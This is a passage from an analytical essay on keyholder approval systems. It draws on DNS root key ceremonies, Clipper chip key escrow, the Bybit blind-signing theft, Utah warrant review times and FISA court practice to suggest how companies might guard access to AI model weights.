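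Four volunteers sent in their deposit-box keys. Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020) describes the plan for the 23 April ceremony, which IANA moved from Culpeper to El Segundo, with minimal attendance and staff standing in for the four. On 7 April, IANA had also amended its key management policy to let staff make signatures further ahead than usual if they have reason to doubt that they can hold later ceremonies on time. IANA must store the extra signatures securely and hold them back until they fall within the usual 180 days. IANA, Verisign and the executives of both must consent.

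With four deposit-box keys and the guard key, the staff had everything they needed to activate a module, which takes three cards. The threshold was still three cards, but nobody from outside the organisation had to be in the room any more. The volunteers' only remaining independence was in choosing whether to send their keys and being able to watch from home. The extra signatures also weakened the normal limit on how far ahead anyone can sign, and IANA held the early ones.

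It was still a reasonable decision, because otherwise signatures might have run out and resolvers around the world would have rejected valid answers. The operation was the usual one, and anyone could check the signatures when IANA published them. A volunteer who had sent in a key lost little, because the job was to confirm that the staff followed the script, and a video shows most of that. A keyholder who judges requests could not lend out a key like this, because whoever received it would also receive the power to decide. In a company, that would probably be somebody who reports to the executive making the request.

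If IANA's sixteen audits were annual, they cover this period too, and the auditors found no exception in a year when staff held the volunteers' keys, because IANA had approved and documented the departure from the usual procedure. A chief executive could use the same route by declaring an emergency, amending the policy and then following the amended policy exactly. As with OPAQUE's manifest, the remedy is to require the keyholders' approval for changes to the rules as well.

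The volunteer writing for APNIC worries that the US government could keep volunteers out, including those from other countries, because both sites are in the United States. He suggests that ICANN consider a site near its offices in Geneva or Singapore. Similarly, three keyholders for model weights who live in different countries are less independent than they seem if one government controls the only building where they can act.

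### The Clipper chip and its escrow agents

In April 1993 the White House announced a microchip that would encrypt phone calls while leaving the government a way to listen. The National Security Agency (NSA) had designed the encryption method and kept it secret. The means to decrypt each phone's calls would be held in escrow, which means left with a third party until set conditions were met.

Two phones with the chip agreed on a fresh key for each call. Each chip also sent a 128-bit block called the Law Enforcement Access Field. It contained the call's 80-bit key, encrypted with a second key unique to that chip, the chip's 32-bit serial number, and a 16-bit checksum for detecting errors. The chip encrypted the whole block with a "family key" that all the chips shared and that investigators' equipment also contained. An agency tapping the line could therefore read the serial number on its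 own, but it needed the chip's unique key to decrypt the call's key.

The manufacturer split each unique key into two components, each as long as the key. One was in effect a string of random bits, and the other was that string combined with the key. Neither component alone revealed anything about the key. Recovering it required both, a 2-of-2 threshold, so either holder could have blocked any request. On 4 February 1994, Attorney General Janet Reno named the holders: the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, and the Automated Systems Division of the Treasury Department.

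She issued rules for releasing the components on the same day. The Justice Department's *Authorization Procedures for Release of Encryption Key Components in Conjunction with Intercepts Pursuant to Title III* (1994) applied to federal criminal wiretaps. They worked as follows:

1. Investigators with legal authority for a wiretap discovered that the calls were encrypted with the chip and read its serial number.
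2. Their agency sent a certification to both escrow agents. It named the agency and the person certifying, and stated that the agency had the necessary legal authority. It gave the date on which that authority ended and a docket number or other reference to its source. It confirmed that the calls used this kind of encryption, and gave the serial numbers of the chip and of the device that would decrypt the calls.
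3. On receiving the certification, each agent had to release its component.
4. If an investigative agency had made the certification, a lawyer from the federal prosecutor's office supervising the case sent the agents written confirmation "as soon thereafter as practicable".
5. By the end of the surveillance, the agency had to lose its ability to decrypt the calls. It could not keep the components.

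Parallel rules covered state investigators and foreign intelligence surveillance.

The list in the second step did not include the court order, the evidence behind it or the name of the person under surveillance. The agents saw a statement that an order existed and a number they could have looked up, but no rule required them to do so. The prosecutor's confirmation could arrive after the agents had sent out the components. An agent who received a complete certification had no grounds for refusing.

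The Justice Department checked each case afterwards. It had to establish that there had been legal authorisation, that only the authorised agency was using the components, and that decryption had stopped on time. It also had to tell the federal courts' administrative office, in its regular wiretap reports, when investigators had used escrowed keys. The escrow agents kept copies of the certifications. These records were useful, but the department doing the checking includes the FBI, the most likely source of requests.

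These rules stated that they created no rights for people whose calls the government intercepted. Breaking them was no basis for excluding evidence that the government had otherwise acquired lawfully. Under ordinary wiretap law, a target could still challenge surveillance that had no valid authorisation. But if an agency had a valid order and the escrow agents released the components without a proper certification, the target had no remedy for the release.

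### The criticism and the government's defence

Civil liberties groups and much of the computer industry opposed the scheme. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a campaign group, collected more than 40,000 signatures against it. Many critics objected that the encryption method was secret and that the NSA, an intelligence agency, had designed it. Others feared that the voluntary standard would become compulsory.

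The objection most relevant to keyholders was that both escrow agents belonged to the executive branch, as did the federal agencies making the requests. Neither agent investigated crimes, but the Treasury, which housed one of them, also ran the Secret Service and the Customs Service at the time, and both of those did. An escrow agent and a requester could therefore have answered to the same cabinet secretary. The agents also had no protection of their own against pressure, and the Attorney General set the rules they applied and could change them.

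The government replied that escrow gave it no new power to intercept calls. In *Don't Worry Be Happy*, a 1994 article in the magazine Wired, Stewart Baker, the NSA's general counsel until that year, argued that the chip kept existing wiretaps useful as encryption spread and that investigators still needed the same legal authority. Splitting the keys meant that no single official could listen in, and the scheme was voluntary.

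This defence is stronger than the critics allowed. In an ordinary criminal case, a judge had already decided whether there were grounds for the wiretap, and the two record-keeping offices had less information and legal training with which to decide again. The offices' job was to make sure that nobody used a key without authorisation, and a procedural role like this can be the right one when somebody competent has already judged the request.

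But the agents didn't have to confirm that anyone had done it. If an investigator had a genuine order to tap a drug dealer's phone but put a journalist's chip number on the certification, both agents would have seen a real docket number, a real agency and a complete form, and would have released the components. Reading the order might have exposed the mismatch. The agents would have had time to read every relevant order, since American courts authorised fewer than 1,000 criminal wiretaps in 1993 and few of them would have involved the chip. They could have done so without judging whether the court was right to grant the order.

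Releasing a key also gave more access than the rules suggested. Each chip's unique key was fixed at manufacture and unlocked the key to every call the chip encrypted. An order might cover 30 days, but someone who kept the key components could also decrypt earlier recordings and later calls. Only the agency's equipment, its honesty and the Justice Department's checks prevented this. Opening model weights for a single use carries the same risk of access beyond what was approved.

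In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* that a user could cheat the system. He worked with a prototype computer card that used the same escrow design. A receiving device refused to decrypt unless the access field's checksum was right, but a 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 possible values. Blaze could feed random fields to his own card until one passed, which took about 42 minutes on average. The resulting message was properly encrypted, but its access field was useless to investigators even with both components. The device could check that the field had the correct form, but not that it contained the right key. The delay made the trick more awkward for live phone calls than for email or stored files.

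The scheme didn't last long enough to test the escrow agents seriously. In July 1994 Vice President Al Gore wrote to Representative Maria Cantwell that the administration would consider other approaches for computer networks, including escrow agents outside government. Few people bought phones with the chip, and the main customer was the Justice Department. By 1996 the chip had been largely abandoned, although the government kept promoting other forms of key escrow for some years. The NSA declassified the encryption method in 1998.

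### When a correct form is enough

The crypto officers and the escrow agents both checked only the procedure, but the two systems differed in what could go wrong after a procedurally correct request.

IANA can list every legitimate use of the root key in advance. A request that matches the list is almost always proper, and any other request is improper by definition. But if a thief took over Verisign's systems and got false keys into an authenticated request, the officers would help sign them in good faith. Verisign's keys last only a quarter, however, and the signatures are public.

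Nobody could have written a list of legitimate wiretaps in advance. Whether a wiretap is proper depends on the person, the evidence and the moment, and two requests with identical paperwork can differ in all three. A wiretap must also stay secret while it is running, so outsiders can't check it as they can check a root signature. The escrow agents therefore had to rely on the requester's honesty and on later checks within the same government. Making the agents independent would not have fixed this alone, because two private firms holding the key components under the same rules would also have released the journalist's key.

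Some requests for model weights could be checked against a list, while others would need judgment. The list could include approved data centres, approved software and the dates of planned moves, much like the conditions in OPAQUE's manifest, and keyholders who check procedure could enforce it against anyone, including the chief executive. Outsiders could not verify the result as they can with the root key, so auditors with access would have to do that. Adding "urgent research" to the list as grounds for releasing an unrestricted model would make the list meaningless. The chief executive might still try to have that purpose added, and whoever approves additions would then have to judge it.

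## The Bybit theft: approvers who could not read what they approved

To enforce even a short, well-written list, a keyholder has to be able to tell which item a request really matches. On 21 February 2025, three people at the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, including its chief executive, approved what they thought was a routine transfer between two of the company's accounts. They had actually given control of the sending account to thieves, who took about $1.5 billion from it. Five days later, the FBI blamed North Korea in an alert titled *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025).

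### What the approvers saw and what they signed

Bybit is a cryptocurrency exchange that holds customers' deposits. It kept a large reserve of ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, in a "cold wallet", an account designed to be kept away from internet-connected systems. Every two or three weeks, when the "hot wallet" that paid customers' withdrawals ran low, staff refilled it from the reserve. Each transfer out of the cold wallet needed approval from any three of six people, according to *Unpacking the $1.4 Billion Bybit Hack*, a lesson from the blockchain training company Cyfrin. The approvers viewed the proposed transfer on a web page run by a provider called Safe, then each approved it on a signing device, a small piece of hardware that holds the person's secret key.

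Ben Zhou, the chief executive, was at home in Singapore that night. He was the last of three executives who had to sign, he told the New York Times in an interview reprinted in the Oman Observer as *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025). In a livestream about two hours after the theft, he said that he had checked that the web address was Safe's and that the destination on the page looked right. According to CriptoNoticias, a Spanish-language news site, his signing device did not clearly show where the money was going. It showed a block of code, which he looked at but did not read in full detail. *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*, by the blockchain security firm CertiK, gives a harsher version of the same livestream, in which Zhou did not verify the data on the device at all.

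He signed. Half an hour later Bybit's chief financial officer phoned and told him, "All of the ethereum is gone."

The attackers had broken into the computer of a developer at Safe and altered the web page so that it displayed the expected transfer while sending a different request to the signing devices. That request replaced the program that governed the wallet, including the rule that three people must approve, with one the attackers had written. They could then take everything in the wallet without anyone's approval.

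The signing devices showed the real request, but in a form that few people could have understood. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025), written for the security company NCC Group, reconstructs what the three approvers probably saw. It compares the intended request with the malicious one and finds that a person could easily mistake one block of data for the other. The most important difference was a single digit marking the type of operation. Even an approver who noticed it might have let it pass, because Bybit had used the same type of operation for a legitimate transfer in January. Rivas, Santos and Sanz concluded that a careful review could have prevented the theft, but they thought the format made mistakes likely.

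People in the industry call this blind signing, which means approving a request when the device can't show what the request will do in terms a person can understand. It can happen to someone who is paying attention. Zhou checked the two things he could read, the web address and the destination, but both came from the page the thieves controlled.

### Independent approvers, shared information

On the day of the theft, security researchers thought that the thieves had infected the signers' computers. The Block's *How the largest crypto exchange hack happened* (2025) explained that this would have required the thieves to identify every signer, infect each one's device, and deceive each of them without raising suspicion. A three-approval rule is supposed to force an attacker to succeed three times in this way.

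One break-in was enough to carry out the theft, according to the investigation by Sygnia, a cybersecurity firm Bybit hired. Sikder (2025) reported the findings in *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds*. Files saved by the web browsers on all three signers' machines contained the same altered page. Someone had changed the page on Safe's servers two days before the theft and replaced it with a clean version two minutes afterwards. Sygnia found no evidence of a break-in at Bybit itself.

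Bybit had an interest in that conclusion, but Safe came to accept it too. On the first day, Safe called a breach of its web page highly unlikely. It then hired the security firm Mandiant, and according to Ledger Insights, Safe's preliminary report confirmed that the thieves had compromised the page but not the wallet program underneath.

Bybit's three approvers were independent in the sense that none could act for another, but they all relied on one source of information. Suppose that each approver misses a bad request 10 per cent of the time, and that all three must approve. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that a bad request gets through is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. But if all three look at the same display and an attacker has made it show a harmless request, they will all approve the bad one, even if each is as careful as before.

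| Arrangement | Chance that a bad request gets through |
|---|---|
| Three approvers with independent information, each missing 10% | 0.1% |
| Three approvers who rely on one false display | 100% |
| The same false display, but one approver also checks a separate source and misses 10% | 10% |
| The same false display, but two approvers check separate sources and each misses 10% | 1% |

Adding approvers does little when they all rely on the same display. Suppose an attacker falsifies the display for 1 bad request in 100, and each approver otherwise independently misses 1 bad request in 10. A bad request then gets through about 1.1 per cent of the time with three approvers and 1.0 per cent with five. If the approvers had independent information, the two extra people would cut the risk from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000. A company worried about a false display gains far more from giving one existing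 approver a separate way to check requests than from adding approvers.

Bybit's three-out-of-six rule was also weaker than the calculation for three approvers suggests. Someone who can put a request to all six people and needs any three to agree has about a 1.6 per cent chance of success, even when every approver has independent information. That is sixteen times the chance with a fixed group of three. A single-rejection rule like Snowflake's removes most of the difference.

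Using separate computers doesn't guarantee that approvers get independent information either. In October 2024 thieves took about $50 million from Radiant Capital, a cryptocurrency lending service, after getting into several developers' machines. The developers' screens showed legitimate transactions while their signing devices received malicious ones. According to CertiK, neither a manual review of the page nor a simulation of the transaction revealed the problem. The theft of $230 million from WazirX, an exchange, in July 2024 followed a similar pattern, according to The Block. Taylor Monahan, a security researcher at the wallet company MetaMask, called the Bybit attack entirely predictable for this reason, according to Blockworks' *Profiting from disaster*. She had told The Block that "the pixels you see on your screen come from somewhere else".

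### Judging the purpose would not have helped

The executives at Bybit had a good answer to every question that a keyholder judging the request would normally ask. The transfer was on schedule, it had an ordinary business purpose, and the money was meant to go to another account Bybit owned. The person approving it ran the company. An approver who phoned the finance team to check that the transfer was genuine would have been told, truthfully, that it was. The only deception was that the executives' devices signed a request that did not match the transfer they had agreed on.

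Both kinds of keyholder therefore first have to find out what their approval will do. Suppose the screen shows an approved data centre but the system copies the weights elsewhere. A keyholder who checks only the procedure could find the site on the approved list, and one who judges purposes could find good reasons for the copy shown, yet both would be approving a different copy.

The false request also changed the wallet's rules while appearing to be an ordinary use of it. A weight keyholder faces the same danger from a request that looks like a routine move of a model but also adds a new approver or lowers the approval threshold. Safe told The Block that Bybit could have switched on a delay for changes of this kind, which would have given anyone watching time to notice the pending change and stop it. A developer could go further by requiring rule changes to go through a separate process,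 with different forms and a longer wait, so that nobody could approve one by accident while approving a copy of the weights.

In a company, whoever maintains the approval page may report to the executive whose requests appear on it, and that executive could then have the page changed without a break-in. The same problem exists without software. If three directors all read the same one-page summary from the chief executive's office, and it leaves out who will run the new data centre, all three will miss that fact. Even if they are independent of the chief executive and free to refuse, nothing in the summary would give them a reason to.

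### What changed afterwards

Bybit's own staff made the first improvement that night. Customers were trying to withdraw about half of the funds on the exchange, and Bybit needed to move about $3 billion of its reserves while parts of Safe's service were down. According to Zhou's account in Cryptonewz (2025), the team wrote new software to verify signatures "on a very manual level", using code based on Etherscan, a public website for looking up Ethereum transactions. They worked through the night, and Bybit soon moved much of its money out of Safe wallets. If the team could build a separate check in a few hours during a crisis, it could have built one beforehand with little effort, and that check would probably have exposed the false request.

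Safe rebuilt its systems and replaced all its credentials. The Safe Ecosystem Foundation, which supports the software's users, said Safe had committed to leading an industry-wide effort to make transactions easier to verify. By 10 March, Rivas and his colleagues had confirmed that Safe's servers rejected any proposal in which the signature did not match the transaction. This closes one gap, but they point out that an attacker who controlled the page could have changed what the signers saw even with this check in place. Approvers therefore still need a way to check transactions without relying on the page.

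One answer is "clear signing", in which the signing device itself decodes the request and displays it in words, so that a false page can't hide it. Some devices already show each field of a request separately. But Rivas and his colleagues explain that a request can contain another operation, and the common standard for readable requests doesn't decode the inner one. A device might display every field accurately and still show the approver the important part as a long string of characters.

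They suggest simplifying the wallet instead. Bybit used a general-purpose program that could carry out almost any operation, although it mostly needed to transfer currency. A program that allowed only transfers could have described every request in plain language, and it would have had no command for replacing itself. The root key ceremonies benefit from a similar restriction. For the most common request for weights, copying a named model to a named site, a developer could build a system that can do only that and shows the model, the site and the amount of data. Retraining and research access are too varied for a system that limited, and keyholders would need technical help to read those requests.

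CertiK recommends that an approver use a second device to work out independently what the request contains, then compare the short verification codes on the two devices. Cyfrin's course, which was last updated in June 2025 and takes just over an hour, covers several tools for this and for decoding transactions. It also argues that executives who sign must be able to read the raw data themselves.

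### Readable requests and people who read them

None of this helps if approvers don't read what they approve. Zhou had more reason than almost anyone to read the code on his device, and by his own account he didn't read all of it. He told the Times that he had a lot of regrets and should have paid more attention to security. The volume of requests doesn't fully explain the lapse, because top-ups happened only every two or three weeks, or roughly twenty times a year. A weight keyholder might well receive requests about as often.

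Readability still matters. Zhou skimmed something that he probably could not have understood, and people soon stop reading text that tells them nothing. If the device had displayed "replace the program that controls this wallet", even a quick glance would have stopped him. Rivas and his colleagues nevertheless advise designers to assume that blind signing is highly likely, and inattentive checking would remain a problem even with perfect displays.

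A company can test whether its keyholders read what they approve. *The $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025), by the security firm Trail of Bits, recommends attack simulations that test people as well as systems. For weight keyholders, a useful drill would be a request that shows one data centre on the web page and another on the signing device. Anyone who approves it has relied on the page. The company could also make skimming harder, for instance by requiring each keyholder to type in the destination shown on the device before the approval counts.

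Software can do part of the reading. Rivas and his colleagues think that an internal service comparing each transaction with preset rules might have prevented the theft, since it would have detected that the transaction was not the transfer it appeared to be. Keyholders could use the time saved to ask why the request was made. But the service has to take the request from the data that the keyholders are about to sign, because one that read the web page would have approved the transaction, as the three executives did.

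## Judges who approve search warrants and surveillance

American judges who approve police searches have much of what a judging keyholder would need. Their job is to decide whether a request is justified, the officer making it can't dismiss them, and nobody can sue them for damages over a ruling. But they hear only from the officer who wants to make the search, and they rely on that officer's written description, as Bybit's executives relied on one that thieves had falsified. Most officers may be honest, but the judge usually has no separate source that would reveal the ones who aren't.

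### What the judge decides, and from what

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution allows a search warrant only on probable cause, which roughly means good reason to believe the police will find evidence of a crime in the place they want to search. The officer must swear to the facts, and the warrant must describe the place and the items sought. It can't allow a broader search than the facts justify, so police looking for a large stolen television may not go through small drawers.

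Courts have deliberately left probable cause vague, according to *Unwarranted Warrants* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025), a study of warrants in Utah. In 1982, a researcher asked 166 judges how certain they had to be to find probable cause. Their answers ranged from 10 to 90 per cent and averaged about 45. In a 2016 survey of 124 judges, the answers averaged about 50 per cent, again with wide disagreement. Keyholders told to refuse "illegitimate" requests would probably disagree at least as much, since they would have no earlier rulings to go by.

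In Utah, officers send warrant requests to judges through an online system. The officer picks a template and fills in the facts, the officer's qualifications, and the people, places and items to search. In some districts a prosecutor usually reads the draft first, and in others only sometimes. The system then alerts the judge on call by email, pager or text message. The judge opens the document and either approves it or rejects it with a reason. Much of an approved warrant is the officer's wording, which the system carries over.

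The suspect isn't told about the request, since they could then hide the evidence, so nobody is there to point out a weak inference or a missing fact. The same officers also return to the same judges, sometimes several times in a week, so judges learn whom to trust and may hesitate to offend people they will keep working with. Some judges and magistrates in a 1970s Virginia survey reasoned that the police know the facts best, so the magistrate should generally issue the warrant. A magistrate who believes this is no longer judging the requests.

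### Three minutes in Utah

Utah's system records, to the second, when an officer submits an application, when the judge first opens it and when the judge decides. De Figueiredo and colleagues obtained these times for nearly every electronic application between March 2017 and January 2020. More than 3,200 officers submitted these applications to nearly 120 judges. UConn Today's *UConn Study of Warrant Reviews Exposes Need for Reform* (2026), from the lead author's university, calls the study the largest quantitative analysis of warrants to date.

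| Outcome | Submissions | Median time from opening to decision |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 29,817 | 2 min 50 s |
| Denied | 2,195 | 6 min 54 s |
| Withdrawn by the officer | 1,453 | 6 min 32 s |
| All | 33,465 | 3 min 3 s |

The median review took about three minutes. In 3,684 cases, roughly one in nine, the judge took a minute or less. Judges approved 93 per cent of applications on the first submission and 98 per cent eventually, after officers had resubmitted some of those that had failed. These figures exclude withdrawn applications; including them lowers the first-time approval rate to about 90 per cent.

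Judges who read every word should take longer over longer documents. In Utah, the correlation between an application's length and the time a judge spent on it was only 0.069, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, although length had a detectable effect once the researchers allowed for other factors. An average adult reads non-fiction at about 240 words a minute. The researchers tested assumed reading speeds of up to 650 words a minute, which is faster than people scan a page for a particular word, and concluded that judges had skimmed or only partly read at least half of the applications they approved.

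But a judge doesn't have to read every word. Many applications are mostly standard text, and drink-driving cases, where police want a blood sample before the alcohol disappears, are nearly all alike. The researchers therefore repeated their analysis without drink-driving cases, resubmissions and standard passages, and the results changed little.

They also looked at 1,863 applications that judges had approved within a minute, leaving out drink-driving cases and resubmissions. The median application was 1,008 words long, but the median length of the facts was only 438 words. Someone scanning just the facts at 650 words a minute would need about 40 seconds, and the median review in this group took 43. More than a third of these applications were almost word for word the same as another one. Some of the fastest approvals could therefore have come from judges who looked at the part that mattered,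 but others could not. One judge took 46 seconds to approve a night-time search without knocking, based on about 2,700 words of detailed facts, which would have required reading about 3,500 words a minute.

The researchers read 231 approved applications chosen at random and found most of them justified and a few very thin. In one, police had found a stolen gun under a car seat and asked for DNA from two people without explaining what the DNA would help to prove. Among 40 approvals that took a minute or less, the researchers found a warrant that a judge had issued in 39 seconds for "a rose gold iPhone" with a clear case and a broken screen protector. It named no owner, so on its face it covered anyone's phone of that description. The researchers thought the mistake was probably harmless, but a clerk with a checklist would have caught it. That is a reason to have someone check the form of a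 request even when a judge will weigh its merits.

Judges also differed a great deal. Some approved nearly everything, while others approved less than 80 per cent. Judges with law degrees were less likely to approve than those without. Former prosecutors were less likely to approve than judges who had never prosecuted, and took about two minutes longer. The researchers had expected former prosecutors to be more lenient and could only guess why they weren't, but people who have worked on applications may know where the weak points are. If so, a company looking for keyholders shouldn't rule out people who used to make such requests.

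Several police officers told the researchers that they knew which judges to avoid and sometimes held an application until a more favourable judge came on shift. The most lenient judges may therefore have received the weakest applications, in which case judges differ even more than their approval rates suggest.

### The dispute over the Utah figures

De Figueiredo and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how long a proper review takes or what share of the applications deserved approval. If officers submit only strong cases, an approval rate of 98 per cent could be about right. Utah did not give them the text of denied applications, so they could not compare those with the approved ones. Their review times are also upper limits on how long a judge spent on an application, since the clock keeps running when the judge answers the phone.

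The Utah judiciary rejects the findings. In KSL NewsRadio's *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions* (2026), it stated that its own data gave an average of about 12 minutes per warrant. This doesn't contradict a median of three minutes, because a few long reviews raise an average but hardly affect a median. In the study, the average was about nine minutes after the researchers removed 17 reviews lasting more than 60 hours, in which the judge had presumably left the application open. Utah Public Radio's *Data* reported an earlier analysis of about 9,400 Utah warrants, in which the average was about eight minutes although more than half of the reviews took less than three.

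The judiciary also said it had pointed out errors in the underlying data almost a year before publication and that the researchers had not corrected them. It did not tell KSL what the errors were. One known concern is that some judges reported being logged out by the software in the middle of a review. If the clock restarted when they logged back in, the recorded time would be too short. The researchers found no evidence of this, but admitted that their copy of the data would probably not show it. Older evidence eases this concern because people, not software, collected it. In a study published in 1985, observers sat in on 84 warrant proceedings in American cities and recorded a median length of two minutes and 12 seconds. According to a review of the Utah study on Jotwell, a site where law professors recommend new scholarship, other states probably have the same shortcomings.

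Lack of time only partly explains the quick reviews. The average judge in the study received about 281 applications in nearly three years. Reviewing them all would take about 14 hours at three minutes each, or about 47 hours at ten minutes each. The work comes in bursts, though, because a judge on call also handles arrest warrants, protective orders and bail, often at night. Most keyholders for model weights would receive far fewer requests but might still skim them.

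Judges also rarely find out that they were wrong to approve a warrant. A defendant can ask the trial court to throw out evidence from a bad warrant, but Utah's court administrator told The Salt Lake Tribune (2018) that such challenges were rare and that several judges he had spoken to had never seen one. A defence lawyer told the paper that asking a judge to rule that a colleague was wrong is hard and often not worth the trouble. An older study of 7,500 cases in three other states found that defendants got physical evidence excluded in only 0.69 per cent of them. Judges do not routinely hear whether a search found anything. A judge who refuses an application annoys an officer straight away, but one who approves weak applications could do so for years without learning of it.

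De Figueiredo and colleagues recommend random audits, in which a second judge reviews some of the first judge's decisions. They also suggest giving judges data on their own habits, since the judges they spoke to were shocked that any review took less than a minute. They advise against a compulsory minimum time, because a judge could simply leave the page open until the time ran out. A company could adopt similar audits and tell its keyholders, after each approval, where the weights went and what people did with them.

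### A court that changes requests before it approves them

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has long had a reputation for approving everything. Congress created it in 1978 to authorise wiretaps and searches aimed at foreign powers and their agents, such as spies and members of foreign terrorist groups. For a wiretap, the government must show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent and uses the phone or account in question. The court usually works in secret, and the target normally never learns of the surveillance.

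The government's figures for 2025 support that reputation if only final applications are counted. In its annual report to Congress, the U.S. Department of Justice (2026) counted 250 final applications that included electronic surveillance. The court approved all of them and changed the orders in eight. The same report gives figures from the courts' administrators, who count applications as the government first proposed them. Of 257 proposals for surveillance or searches, the court granted 157 as proposed, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three completely, so about 39 per cent were not granted as proposed.

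The two counts differ because most of the review happens before there is a final application. Reggie Walton, then the court's presiding judge, described the process in letters to the Senate Judiciary Committee (Walton, 2013). The government normally has to submit a near-final draft at least seven days before it wants a ruling. One of the court's lawyers reads it, usually telephones the Justice Department with questions, and writes an analysis of its weaknesses for the judge. The judge may ask for more facts, shorten the period of surveillance, impose reporting duties or call a hearing, where a Justice Department lawyer and a witness from the investigating agency must appear. The government can then amend the application, argue for the original or drop it. It often changes or drops applications after learning that a judge would not approve them, and the dropped ones are not counted as final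 applications.

Between July and September 2013, 24.4 per cent of the matters before the court changed substantively after it asked questions or acted, not counting corrections of typing errors. Walton believed that the three months were typical, but warned that because the changes came from informal conversations, deciding whether a change was substantive and whether the court had caused it was partly a matter of judgment. He also pointed out that ordinary courts approved an even larger share of criminal wiretaps, turning down five of 13,593 applications from 2008 to 2012.

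CIO, a technology news site, quoted the law professor Stephen Vladeck, who considered the figure "practically useless without a deeper sense of the nature of the push back". A request for one more paragraph of evidence and a refusal to tap a particular phone would each count as one change. Texas Public Radio (2013) carried another criticism, that the court's staff could seem to work in close partnership with the government's lawyers, whom they might meet two or three times a week. Walton's letter gave that as the maximum and one or two meetings a month as the minimum. The court had also sat inside the Justice Department's headquarters until 2009, when it moved to the federal courthouse.

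This closeness probably helps the reviewer catch mistakes, because a government lawyer can answer a question by phone instead of in a formal filing. It can also turn the reviewer into a co-author who wants the application to succeed. The written analyses are a sensible protection. The court keeps them with the judge's notes, so a judge who later considers a renewal can see what worried the previous one. Keyholders could keep similar records, which would also be useful to an outside auditor.

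### Facts that the court could not check

In October 2016 the court approved surveillance of Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's presidential campaign, whom the FBI suspected of working with Russian intelligence. It renewed the order three times in 2017. Prosecutors never charged Page with a crime. In December 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general, an internal watchdog, compared the applications with the FBI's own files and found 17 significant errors and omissions, seven in the first application.

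Some of the missing facts counted in Page's favour. He had told another US agency about some of his contacts with Russian intelligence officers, and the FBI knew this but did not tell the court. The applications also relied on reports by Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer. In January 2017, Steele's main source gave the FBI an account that conflicted with parts of those reports, but the later renewals did not disclose the conflict. An FBI lawyer altered an email to state that Page had not been a source for the other agency, and later pleaded guilty to making a false statement. The Justice Department eventually conceded that the last two orders had lacked sufficient evidence. The inspector general found no documents or testimony showing that political bias had led the FBI to seek the surveillance, but he found its explanations for the errors unsatisfactory.

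Four different judges signed the four orders, but like Bybit's three approvers, they all depended on one source of information. The court's staff could have questioned anything in the application but had no reason to ask about an email they had never seen. Walton's figures on changes measure how closely the court examined what the government gave it, and an application that omits a damaging fact may well prompt fewer questions than an honest one.

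To prevent factual errors, the FBI had required agents since 2001 to keep a file with a supporting document for every factual statement in an application. In March 2020 the inspector general published initial findings on 29 applications from eight FBI field offices. The FBI could not find the file for four of them. In each of the other 25, his staff found apparent errors or statements without adequate support, about 20 per application on average. His full audit in September 2021 counted more than 400 failures to follow the procedure in the 29 applications. It also reported that the files for roughly 180 of more than 7,000 other applications were missing, destroyed or incomplete.

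Most of the errors were minor. The Justice Department and the FBI told the court about 209 errors in the 29 applications and considered four of them material. Taken alone, these results suggest carelessness more than deception, and they do not show that the court would have decided many cases differently. But this part of the inspector general's work compared each statement with the file meant to support it. It was not designed to find facts that agents left out, which can mislead a judge even when every statement is accurate and which were the more serious problem in Page's case.

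Unlike the Clipper chip's escrow agents, who never saw the evidence behind a wiretap, the surveillance court's judges saw pages of it but could still miss important facts. A keyholder judging a request for weights could also miss something important if the chief executive accurately described a new data centre but left out who would run it.

### Accuracy checks and outside advocates

Within days of the inspector general's report, the court's presiding judge publicly rebuked the FBI and ordered the government to explain how it would make future applications accurate. The court then appointed David Kris, a former head of the Justice Department's national security division, to assess the reply. He found the FBI's proposals insufficient, and in March 2020 the court ordered further steps. It also barred FBI staff who were under disciplinary review over the Page applications from working on new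 ones.

The most useful changes dealt with omissions. Agents had to ask specifically for information that might weaken the case, including from informants' handlers, and confirm that they had passed it on. Justice Department lawyers also began testing some applications for completeness by searching the wider case file for facts that should have been included. This is a better test than checking the supporting documents, but it takes more work, so it covers only a sample. The 2021 audit covered applications from before these changes, so it doesn't show whether they worked.

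The other remedy is to give the court someone to argue with the government. After Edward Snowden's disclosures, the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 required the court to have a panel of outside lawyers and other experts with security clearances. The court must appoint one when an application raises a new or significant question of law, unless it finds that an appointment would not be appropriate. The Act also requires the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts to publish yearly figures on the court's work, including the number of appointments and of findings that an appointment was not appropriate, so the public could see if the court stopped using advocates.

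There is evidence that advocates can change results. In 2018 the court reviewed the FBI's rules for searching communications already collected under section 702, a law that allows surveillance of foreigners abroad. Outside advocates argued that the rules did not protect Americans well enough. The court agreed in part, and a higher court upheld the main part of its ruling in 2019. The FBI then had to keep better records of searches about Americans and write down its reasons before opening certain results. In 2024 Congress passed a law requiring the court to appoint an advocate whenever it reviews the government's annual section 702 submission, unless this would be inappropriate or cause undue delay. The 2024 law also added requirements for sworn statements of fact in applications to target individuals.

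No advocate took part in the Page case, and one might not have found the problem. The 2015 law was aimed mainly at legal questions, while the errors in his case were factual. An advocate who reads only the application can point out gaps in its reasoning, but someone has to search the FBI's files to learn that a source has contradicted an earlier report. The equivalent in a company would be a person whose job is to argue against releasing the weights and who may read the internal emails and contracts behind a request. This is easier for companies than for the police in one respect, because most requests for weights can be shown to at least some of the people who might object.

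### Reading an approval rate

An approval rate mixes the quality of the requests with the quality of the reviewer. Suppose that three reviewers each approve 98 of every 100 requests and never refuse a proper one. They could still be doing very different work:

| Proper requests per 100 | Improper requests refused | Approval rate | Improper requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98 | 2 of 2 | 98% | 0 |
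| 90 | 2 of 10 | 98% | 8 |
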